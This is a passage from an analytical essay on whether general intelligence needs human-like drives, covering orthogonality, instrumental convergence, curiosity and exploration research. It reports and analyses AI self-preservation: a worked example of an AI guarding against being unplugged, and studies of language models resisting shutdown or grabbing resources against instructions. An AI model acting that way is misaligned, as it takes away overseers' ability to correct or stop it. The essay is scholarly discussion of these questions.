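The example would then be strong evidence. But humans came from natural selection, which gives drives to nearly every animal, clever or not. If an evolved intelligence would have drives 98 per cent of the time even when intelligence didn't require them, her new probability should be

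0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.505

She has learned almost nothing. The figures are invented, but the large difference between the two results doesn't depend on their exact values. An example is weak evidence that a feature is required if the process that produced the example would have included the feature anyway.

The human case is more useful to someone deciding what to build. Copying a design that works is often sensible, especially when nobody has a good theory of the alternatives. Minai suggests giving artificial agents more animal-like drives, partly because people would find such agents easier to understand and train. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that whether an AI should have emotion depends on its purpose. The survey uses "emotion" to mean a controlled system of internal drives and valuation, not rage or panic. It finds no need for emotion in narrow or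 purely computational tasks, where emotion might make a system less objective and less efficient. These are reasons to give some AIs drives, but they don't show that an AI needs drives to be intelligent.

### Bakshi's test

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, accepts that researchers have only one example of general intelligence, and describes this as a condition they have to work under, not a bias to apologise for. To avoid mistaking human peculiarities for requirements, Bakshi proposes a necessity test. It starts from a definition of general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. A property counts as a requirement only if a system without it would fall short of this definition in some substantial class of domains.

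This is a sensible test because it checks what would go wrong without the property. Some drives pass it and others don't. Hunger fairly clearly fails. A computer in a data centre gets its electricity from the building, and it is hard to think of a subject it couldn't learn without feeling hungry. A mobile robot does have to recharge, but it could read a battery gauge and plan accordingly.

Minai puts self-preservation at the root of the hierarchy. A machine does have to survive to keep learning, but almost any long-term project gives it a reason to survive, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. Minai also points out that artificial agents could easily replicate their minds. If a copy can carry on, the loss of one machine matters much less than the death of an animal.

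Curiosity is harder to test. A system that never investigated anything would fail the test, but a system without the feeling of curiosity might investigate for other reasons. The test has to remove the drive and leave everything else in place, including any other mechanism that could lead the system to investigate.

A ranking of outcomes has the strongest case for being necessary of the properties considered. A system without preferences would have no basis for choosing between learning French and printing random letters. This supports the version of the claim in which an AI needs some goals, though the ranking could come from a user's instructions, as Ma and Narayanan suggest.

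Bakshi's definition also allows the system enough time and information, which makes the test easier to pass without drives. Slow calculation might replace a quick feeling if there is no hurry. A drive could therefore be unnecessary by Bakshi's definition and still be very hard to replace in a machine with limited time.

Bakshi's own results are less decisive than the test. Bakshi starts with thirty candidate requirements and removes seven, all for overlapping with others on the list and none for being unnecessary to a general intelligence. Bakshi fully examines only six of the remaining twenty-three. The other seventeen include curiosity, emotion, the formation of one's own goals and evolutionary history. Bakshi writes that these seventeen meet the paper's criteria "as conceptual claims", yet treats the necessity of curiosity as unresolved and that of self-generated goals as one of the most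 contested questions in the field. Bakshi also acknowledges that a risk of anthropocentrism remains and that the method is easier to state than to carry out.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Saying that no good argument supports the necessity claim is different from saying that the claim is false. To defend the first position, someone has to show where each existing argument fails, but they don't have to produce a working AI without drives.

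In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky goes further and warns against almost any claim about all minds. He considers every mind that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. A claim about all of them has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He also anticipates the reply that anything without the property is "by definition" not a mind, which he regards as avoiding the question.

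The huge number matters less than it seems to. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and his proof covers programs of every length, however many there are. Most strings of a trillion bits also don't describe anything intelligent, and nobody knows how varied the intelligent ones are. One commenter on the essay asked for a reason to believe that this space of minds exists at all, and another asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind. A more modest point survives these objections. A claim about every possible general intelligence needs a reason that applies to all of them, as Turing's proof applies to all programs, and facts about humans alone can't provide one.

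Mitchell puts the burden of proof on defenders of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separate from emotions and cultural biases. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that a purely rational machine would work. But psychology and neuroscience study people and other animals, whose reasoning and emotions evolved together, so they would be unlikely to provide evidence that a machine could reason without emotion, even if one could.

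The burden of proof therefore depends on what someone claims. Minai needs an argument that covers every general intelligence, and a company that promises a generally intelligent machine without drives needs some evidence that it will work. Someone who thinks the question is open doesn't need to provide either.

### Whether human motives appear by themselves

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued against the assumption that human-like motives come with intelligence and that a designer would have to suppress them. The example is an AI that someone punches on the nose. When a human is punched, adrenaline rises and fists form without any conscious decision. A young AI would notice an unexpected bad event and might decide not to stand there next time. It might eventually work out that hitting back deters attackers, but it would then hit back to serve its existing goals, not from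 an urge. The human urge depends on complicated machinery that evolved because retaliation helped our ancestors. Yudkowsky wrote that such adaptations "don't just materialize spontaneously in source code".

He said the same about selfishness. Human goals centre on the self because selection acted mainly on individuals. A self-centred goal system is "something that's added, not something that's taken away", so an AI without self-interest would have no selfish impulses to suppress.

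People often replied to Yudkowsky that an AI would give itself the instinct to hit back because instincts are faster. He answered that speed matters much more to brains, which have to prepare their reactions in advance because neurons manage about 200 steps a second. The processors he had in mind ran at two billion steps a second. An AI that decided each time whether to hit back would be perhaps 1 per cent slower at most, and it could hold back when hitting would do more harm than good.

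This argument fits software that programmers write line by line better than it fits a language model. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which includes many descriptions of people hitting back, so training might instil human-like motives that nobody chose to include. In 2001, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might instead try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears.

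The argument gives good reason to doubt that intelligence automatically brings human motives with it, but it doesn't show that an AI could function without them. A defender of the necessity claim could accept everything Yudkowsky says about the punch and reply that developers will have to build the drives in. To support that reply, the defender would have to identify something that drives do and no other mechanism could.

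## Whether intelligence can be combined with any final goal

The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could be as intelligent as a person and want nothing except to count grains of sand. If such a machine is possible, general intelligence does not require human wants. Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles on a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point.

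### The weak and strong forms

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal an agent could work out how to achieve, some possible agent pursues that goal intelligently. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and that its thinking involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal.

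Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which aliens pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble buying wire, building factories and keeping themselves fed while they did this. Most of their thinking would go into factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce and whether another plan would produce more. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer these questions at least as well as people who only wanted the money. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this failure also made it a worse planner.

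Neither form of the thesis covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The thesis also doesn't imply that every design can have every goal. Some designs can only pursue things like a reward signal, and it would be hard to give them any other goal.

### Bostrom's arguments

Bostrom argues that an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury and its young. But an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like this than one with human values.

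The comparison shows that the usual reason for expecting familiar motives in an alien doesn't apply to a machine. It doesn't show that a sand-counter could be intelligent. For that, Bostrom relies on a second argument:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
2. An agent can use this skill in the service of any goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

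The second premise is easy to accept for simple planners, since a navigation program can find the way to a casino as easily as to a hospital. It is harder to accept for an agent that must learn about the world before it can plan. Minai would say that such an agent needs curiosity and a concern for its own survival, whatever its other goals. Heylighen rejects the thesis because what an evolved organism learns depends on its needs.

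Mathematical descriptions of ideal agents give some support to the second premise. Researchers can write formulas for agents that pursue any goal inserted into them, but these agents need impractical amounts of computing power. According to Arbital, in early 2017 the best formulas for agents that can also reason about changing themselves needed time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size 5 took 2 to the power of 2⁵ steps, or about 4.3 billion, one of size 10 would take more steps than there are atoms in the visible universe. These formulas are decent evidence for the weak form, but much weaker evidence about machines that anyone could run.

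Bostrom also considers whether intelligence might bring certain beliefs that then produce certain motives. The philosopher David Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI that counts grains of sand could learn everything there is to know about kindness and go on counting. Bostrom's claim could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motive that came from a belief, or an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs in question.

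A related worry is that wanting only to count sand seems irrational. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. For example, he could book the cheapest and most painful dentist for next Tuesday without being mistaken about any of the facts.

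### What the weak form rules out

The weak form is enough to refute the strictest version of the claim that human goals are necessary, which is that no general intelligence could exist without them. A general intelligence whose final goal was to count grains of sand would only have to be possible to be a counterexample, even if nobody ever built it.

But the usual ways of making an AI could still tend to produce human goals. The word "orthogonal" can be misleading because statisticians use it to mean uncorrelated, and the weak form doesn't settle whether intelligence and goals are correlated. Similarly, a wine waiter can hate wine, but few do. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal one chooses.

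A sand-counter might also need some human-like machinery. For example, it might have to learn from something that works like pain, even though avoiding pain wasn't part of its final goal. The thesis allows this because it concerns what an agent pursues for its own sake and doesn't specify how the agent learns or what directs its attention. But anyone who thinks an intelligent machine must value its own survival *for its own sake* has to reject the thesis, because Bostrom's sand-counter values only the count.

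The thesis assumes that the agent has a final goal, so it can't settle whether an intelligent system needs one.

### Whether an intelligent system would correct its goal

Many people feel that a really clever AI would work out the right morality and drop a silly goal. Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* largely to make these people give positive arguments for their view instead of assuming it.

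Bostrom's answer allows for the possibility that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully grasps them will act on them. An agent could still be a superb planner while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them fully. This answer depends on his narrow definition of intelligence. Someone who includes moral understanding in the definition can deny the thesis, but redefining the word would not make a sand-counting AI any less capable of getting sand.

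There is also reason to expect an intelligent agent to keep its goal. In an example on Arbital, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill some if he took it. In the same way, an AI that wants paperclips would foresee that swapping this goal for kindness would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that might make keeping promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals. But it would do this because of the goals it already had.

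Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, raised a logical rather than moral objection to stories in which an AI follows its instructions literally, with disastrous results. One such story came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. In it, a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easiest to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

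Loosemore argues that any system clever enough to do this would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. So when its programmers protest that the jars are nothing like what they meant, it has good evidence of a mistake. Yet in the stories it carries on anyway. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this behavior the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks that a system which knew it was fallible could not coherently act as though its conclusions were beyond question, and that it would probably notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

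The usual reply is that the system may not have made a mistake by its own standard. Suppose its goal is to maximise a score that a fixed formula calculates from brain activity. It can know, without contradiction, that the programmers meant something else and that jars would produce the highest score. Knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to check that jars would raise the score, but no reason to switch to a different score. Similarly, a couple who learn that selection favoured sex because it led to children do not conclude that their contraception is an error.

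This reply works for an AI that pursues a fixed formula, but not for one whose goal is to do what its programmers mean, because the programmers' protests are then evidence about what that goal is. Whether the AI would stop at the jars therefore depends on which kind of goal it has, which its intelligence doesn't determine.

Loosemore also doubts that anyone could build a general intelligence around a fixed formula. The design he criticises stores goals as explicit statements, breaks them into subgoals and picks whatever maximises a calculated score. In the design he prefers, which he calls swarm relaxation, a very large number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Both thought and motivation work this way, so a single badly stated goal can't make the whole system misbehave. For example, a babysitter told only to keep a child happy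 won't feed it sweets until midnight, because the babysitter also considers the child's teeth, its bedtime and what the parents would say.

In 2014 Loosemore counted no general intelligences of the first kind and about seven billion of the second, all of them people. Humans count as a single example here, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Language models give his view some further support, because what they learn is spread over billions of parameters and no single parameter contains a goal.

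Loosemore may well be right about design, but his argument doesn't show that an AI would have human goals. A system governed by a large set of weak constraints could still end up with the goal of arranging pebbles in neat rows. He says that his objection does not assume that machines would share human values.

### Whether selection would weed out strange goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the writer lumpenspace, concedes that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible but denies that training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce one. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that selection favours agents whose goals help increase their own intelligence.

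The essay's main reason is that a narrow goal is hard to maintain. Each time a paperclip-maker revises its theory of physics, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It may face rivals that pursue general ability directly and have neither burden. The essay also points out that human drives broadened once people became clever. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has grown into an urge to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

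Commenters replied that all of this concerns which minds are likely to arise, whereas the thesis concerns which minds are possible. One thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more common than others, but read even the strong form as a claim about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, without competitors. Another defended the essay because it explicitly accepts the weak form and attacks only the strong one. Arbital's wording supports the first commenter, but the essay's question is still reasonable to ask about AIs that companies train and sell.

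In the comments on Arbital's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a toy calculation that helps to show how much it would matter if a goal put an AI at a disadvantage. Two projects compete, and the productivity of each varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap matters more in a longer contest, where luck averages out, or in one with more competitors. The essay's argument is therefore weak for a single race and stronger for a long struggle among many AIs. It is weakest if one AI wins early and prevents further competition, a possibility the essay calls "the real crux". The essay argues that even an unrivalled AI would have to keep getting cleverer to stay in control.

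Christiano also has doubts about the strong form, and considered 99 per cent confidence in it far too high. Perhaps an efficient system can only pursue goals about its own inputs, or perhaps complicated goals always take a little extra effort. If so, he thought, human values were much more likely to be affected than the goal of making paperclips. The essay doesn't predict human values either, only that selection will favour more intelligence. So the strong form could be false without that supporting the claim that an AI needs goals like ours.

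### Whether an AI needs goals at all

Everyone in these disputes assumes that the AI wants something, and Soares argues for this assumption. He considers long tasks in a large and surprising world, such as a new kind of engineering project, where suppliers fail, parts don't fit and the first plan turns out to be wrong. An AI that switched to a different target at each setback would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. Soares says that such an AI "wants" the target in a behaviourist sense, meaning that the word describes its behaviour rather than its feelings.

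His example, adapted from Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to say that it does. A chess program already behaves a little like this, because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

Soares thinks that humans have lasting wants for the same reason, but he expects the details of human emotion to be specific to the human brain. He also doubts that an AI would want exactly what its developers trained it to pursue, just as people ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them instead of inclusive fitness.

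Soares admits that the argument is vague and calls its main point almost tautological. That makes the point hard to deny, but it supports only the version of the necessity claim in which an AI needs some goal, and that goal might come from a user and last no longer than the job. For example, a removal man works persistently to get a piano up three flights of stairs, but doesn't care where it stands once he has finished.

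Other arguments for goals, known as coherence arguments, suggest that an agent does best if it puts consistent values on outcomes and maximises the expected total. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a pound for each swap it prefers. If it starts with tea, it will pay to swap to juice, then to coffee, then back to tea, and end up with the drink it started with and three pounds poorer. Some people infer from such arguments that advanced AI will tend to become goal-directed. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has disputed this inference, and the research group AI Impacts has published a reply defending it.

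The inference is weaker than it looks. Bostrom observes that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them, and the same seems true of inconsistent preferences among drinks. Consistency also rules out little, since a machine that did nothing would be consistent if it preferred doing nothing to everything else.

A better sign of a goal is that behaviour changes sensibly when the facts change. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is combining goals with knowledge of the world. A woman who wants to run the Boston marathon trains and eats well, and if she also wants to avoid injury, she trains differently. Dickinson's experiment with the rat and the lever relies on the same idea. A machine could pass a similar test without feeling hunger or anything else.

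### Why self-protection need not be a drive

An AI with almost any goal could have a reason to protect itself, so an AI that does so does not necessarily have a survival instinct. This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The ones he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

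Suppose the sand-counter has 1,000 days of counting left and a 1 per cent chance of being unplugged tomorrow. It could remove this risk by spending one day fitting a backup battery. Without the battery, it would lose an average of ten days of counting (1 per cent of 1,000), so it should fit one. If it had only fifty days left, it would lose an average of half a day, so it should keep counting instead. It does not fear being unplugged in either case. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that systems tend to protect themselves because being disabled would stop their progress towards almost any objective.

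The example also shows that the tendency has limits, which some philosophers think are severe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's conclusion that we shouldn't think an agent's choices are more likely than not to promote its own survival. Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek something, developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident that the agent they have built won't seek it.

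Tests of language models fit this mixed picture. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave ten models tasks in which a shortcut, such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources, would help them succeed but break an important user instruction. Across 1,680 runs, the models took these shortcuts relatively rarely. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent. The behaviour would probably be spread more evenly if having a task were enough to produce it.

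Even a clear case of resistance to shutdown can be hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested in 2025 that earlier evidence of self-preservation might result from conflicting instructions. A model told both to finish its work and to accept being switched off may keep working because it gave more weight to the first instruction.

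One way to tell an instrumental goal from a drive would be to make survival useless, an idea borrowed from the rat experiment. A sand-counting machine that knew an exact copy of itself was ready to take over would have hardly any reason to resist being unplugged, while a machine with something like an animal's fear of death would resist anyway.

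## Whether curiosity, pain and boredom do work that nothing else can

Feelings are useful to the animals that have them. A curious rat finds the new grain store, a burnt child keeps away from the stove, and a bored clerk starts looking for a better job. This suggests another argument for the necessity claim:

1. Curiosity makes animals learn, pain makes them avoid harm, and boredom gets them out of ruts.
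2. A generally intelligent machine must also learn, avoid harm and get out of ruts.
3. So it needs curiosity, pain and boredom.

Premise 1 is plausible. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that seeking information matters so much to learning that animals may have come to value it for its own sake. Activities that yield no information may have become unpleasant for the same reason, which would explain boredom. Premise 2 is hard to deny, because a machine that ignored everything unfamiliar and repeated all its mistakes would learn few skills.

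The conclusion is doubtful even if the premises are true. They show that the machine needs certain work done, but the conclusion follows only if nothing except curiosity, pain or boredom can do it. Similarly, someone who has to get up at six needs something to wake them, but either a cockerel or an alarm clock could do it.

### Curiosity and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this argument. They think animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody could foresee. They also agree that an AI with no interest in learning would do badly. But they say the argument leaves out an option besides taking delight in discovery and never investigating anything. An AI could investigate whenever it expected the answer to be worth the trouble.

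The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts. Decision analysts have measured it since the 1950s. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes several measures, including the expected monetary gain and the most someone should pay for the information.

Suppose an agent has ten pulls left on a machine with two levers. One lever always pays 5. The agent has never tried the other, which has a 30 per cent chance of being a good lever that always pays 10. Otherwise it always pays 0. An agent that stays with the known lever gets 50. If it tries the unknown lever first and the lever is good, it keeps pulling it and gets 100. If the lever is bad, it wastes one pull, goes back to the known lever and gets 45. On average, trying the unknown lever first yields

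0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45 = 61.5

So the agent should try the unknown lever, even though a single pull yields only 3 on average. If the agent knew in advance which kind of lever it was, it would expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, which is 15 more than it would get by never trying the lever. Finding out by trial reduces that gain by 3.5 on average, to 11.5, because seven times in ten the agent loses a pull worth 5.

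The information is worth less when the agent has fewer pulls left to use it, but the trial costs the same:

| Pulls left | Known lever only | Unknown lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 |

The trial is worthwhile if at least three pulls remain. An agent that did this calculation would try new things early on and stop trying them towards the end. It might look curious, but the calculation doesn't involve any feeling.

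The example is easy because it supplies all the probabilities. Someone who notices an odd patch of soil can't list everything that might be under it, and a person with an instinct to dig might find treasure that a calculating machine would miss. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the instinct exists because investigating some kinds of things paid off in the past. A machine could examine the same record and form a general idea of information that proves useful for reasons nobody could have guessed. It might then always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. It could also revise this policy much faster than evolution revises an instinct. They add that human curiosity is far from ideal, since students often find the physics of lightning duller than stories about Thor.

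This reply is convincing for a machine with plenty of experience, its own or other people's, but less so for a beginner. A baby has no record of which investigations were useful, so it needs some other reason to start putting things in its mouth. Evolution gives the baby some benefit from its ancestors' experience, and a language model can get something similar from human writing. A machine with neither would need a built-in tendency to explore, though this could be as crude as trying things at random.

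Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI without the feeling of curiosity would give it to itself. People open car doors to get into cars, and nobody wishes for a drug that would make opening the door enjoyable. Someone who took it might open and close the door all day instead of driving anywhere. Similarly, a chess player who grew fond of pawns would probably play worse than one who protected them only when it helped to win.

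The pawn comparison only works for a player who can already tell when a pawn matters. A beginner can't calculate to the end of the game and usually does better with a rule such as "don't give pawns away". If an AI is more like the beginner when it decides what to investigate, a built-in liking for new information might help.

### Pain and corrected predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that pain began as a reflex that pulled part of the body away from whatever was damaging it, perhaps without involving a brain. Evolution later added a general signal for "don't do that again". Humans can anticipate the pain, so even thinking about the action feels bad.

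A machine can learn from harm by correcting its predictions, like the imaginary AI with 200 wants. Suppose a delivery robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain ramp is slippery. It falls half the time on slippery ramps and once in a hundred times on others. If it falls on its first attempt, the probability that the ramp is slippery becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

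A robot can learn from one fall to take the stair lift next time, without suffering. Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best humans, also plays without pleasure or pain to motivate it.

Besides teaching, pain interrupts whatever a person is doing and keeps them from running on a sprained ankle for weeks afterwards. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, although they know that fire burns. This supports the argument from function, but these people lack a warning signal as well as an unpleasant feeling. Someone who gets no signal from a cracked bone can't correct any predictions about it. A robot could instead have a sensor that cuts the power when a joint overheats and a record of which joints need repair.

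People tend to ignore painless warnings, such as an engine light on the dashboard. That is some reason to think the unpleasantness of pain matters in humans, who have many other things competing for their attention. A machine that gave the engine light its proper weight in every decision wouldn't need the warning to be painful. It would still need to prefer a working engine to a broken one, but perhaps only as a means to another goal, such as making deliveries.

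### Boredom and the choice between exploring and exploiting

An agent explores when it tries something in order to learn about it, and exploits when it uses the best option it already knows. Time spent on one is unavailable for the other. The two-lever machine is about the simplest case. With hundreds of levers, a sensible agent would try some, work out how much they vary, and then stay with a good one until time ran out.

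Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends its first million years using up a galaxy to try every plausible kind. When further improvements become tiny, it turns its other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that same kind until the end of time. It understands that a human would find the rest of its life unbearably dull, but it doesn't care.

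The cheesecake example depends on tastes and recipes staying the same. If the best option can change, as when a restaurant gets a new cook, a good agent has to keep checking the others. But it could check on a schedule, say once every hundred meals, without getting bored with what it usually eats.

Human boredom also only loosely matches the need to explore. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, summarised by MinibearRex (2013), points out that people want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if the colours on the screen change, but not with breathing or thinking. People want a steady supply of new experiences even when they have nothing more to gain from them. This part of boredom serves no function for a machine, so the argument from function can't show that a machine would need it.

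Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information. But they allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI that was rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, though they expect those instincts to differ from human curiosity.

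### When exact calculation is impossible

The calculation for the two levers is short because the agent learns everything it needs from one pull. In most situations, an agent learns only a little from each action, and what it learns affects what it should try next. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) explain in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* that an exact solution is often infeasible to compute, even in very simple environments. The agent has to consider every situation it might reach and everything it might believe by then, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. An agent that can choose among six moves at each step and looks twenty moves ahead has about 3.7 quadrillion sequences to consider, before allowing for different outcomes.

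One substitute that needs little computation is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a simple version, the bonus on the *n*th visit to a place is 1 ÷ √*n*, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent finds new rooms rewarding, rather as a curious animal does, without estimating what it might learn in them.

A better version of the argument from function concerns machines that people can build. Any such machine will be too slow to calculate the value of information exactly, so it may need a built-in liking for novelty, even if an ideal reasoner could perhaps do without curiosity. One of the best-known tests of this idea used old video games.

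### Novelty bonuses and archives in Atari games

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, the player explores a maze of rooms, collects keys and avoids traps. Even a perfect player makes hundreds of moves between rewards, so a program that learns only from the score gets very little feedback. Rewards are even rarer in *Pitfall*.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learns to play a game and gets a bonus for novelty. The method uses two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen of the game into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers. It predicts them well for screens like the ones it has seen often, but makes large errors on unfamiliar ones. The bonus is the size of the error.

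The first network's numbers are meaningless, but the second network can eventually learn to predict them because they are always the same for the same screen. By contrast, an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. When Burda and colleagues tried a bonus for errors about what would happen next, the agent scored 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It moved back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated a move at random, so it could never be sure which room it would end up in.

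With the random-network bonus, the program averaged 8,152 points. The same kind of program without a bonus averaged 2,497, and an average human scored 4,753. Even when it received no reward for points, the program with the bonus found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. This was strong evidence that a simple reward for novelty can produce useful exploration. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) also found that programs with various novelty bonuses did better at this game than one that explored through occasional random moves.

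The bonus was still only a proxy for useful information. Once the program had collected the points it had learned to get, it often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. It also failed to plan ahead. Finishing the first level requires saving two of the four keys for the last two doors, but the program usually used them on doors that were easier to find. On *Pitfall* it scored −3, no better than the program without a bonus.

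In *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argued that earlier programs lost track of promising places or failed to get back to them. Their program, Go-Explore, instead keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each. It picks one, returns to it by reloading a saved copy of the game, makes random moves from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. In a second stage, a neural network learns from the best routes until it can play well even when the game varies at random.

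| Program | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the score only (2018) | 2,497 | 0 |
| Random-network bonus (2018) | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore (2021) | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with extra game information (2021) | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The extra information included the player's position, the room number and the keys collected. With it, Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million points on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

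Reloading saved games is a large advantage that no animal has. Another version of Go-Explore had to play its way back to each place instead, and it still averaged 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the extra information. Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore directly with a program that had a novelty bonus, using a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Go-Explore quickly found ways to do it. The program with the novelty bonus sorted situations in the same way, but it never earned the reward for the task in a billion frames of training, fifty times as many as Go-Explore used.

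Go-Explore shows that a program can explore very well without a reward for novelty. Its programmers still wrote rules that made it store new situations and return to promising ones, so it isn't evidence that a program can explore well with nothing built in. It explores by a third method, different from both rewarding novelty and calculating the value of information, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

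### How language models explore

Language models start out knowing a lot about what tends to be worth trying, but early ones often used this knowledge badly. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models mostly failed at lever problems unless someone summarised the results so far. In its own experiments, models were good at suggesting a short list of options to explore when there were too many to test.

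Arumugam and Griffiths got better exploration by making models follow an explicit procedure. In the word game Wordle, for example, one model guesses the hidden word from notes on what the agent has and hasn't learned about it. A second plays as if the guess were right, and a third updates the notes with the result. The guesses vary while the agent is uncertain and converge as it learns, so it explores without a bonus for novelty. The method worked less well in larger environments where actions had random effects.

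More recent models can do some of this by themselves. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice of three levers and measured how much reward they lost, on a scale from 0 for always pulling the best lever to 1 for always pulling the worst. It compared them with UCB1, a standard formula that favours levers with good results but adds a bonus for those it has tried less often. When the levers had meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B lost about 0.16 and UCB1 lost 0.15. When the worst lever was labelled "Highest", Qwen's loss rose to 0.79 in one version of the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 0.27 in the same version.

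The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative numbers, even though the gaps between the levers were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had probably learned from text what rewards normally look like, so negative numbers made a lever seem worse than usual. The extra exploration looks a little like an animal searching harder when it is in pain, but this explanation gives it a different cause.

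Some developers add novelty bonuses when they train language models, but the bonuses need limits. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that a model can earn some of these bonuses by writing incoherent text, which counts as new. *CDE* (2025) limits its curiosity bonus to a fraction of the reward for the task. *Count Counts* (2025) filters out isolated bonuses to prevent "aimless exploration".

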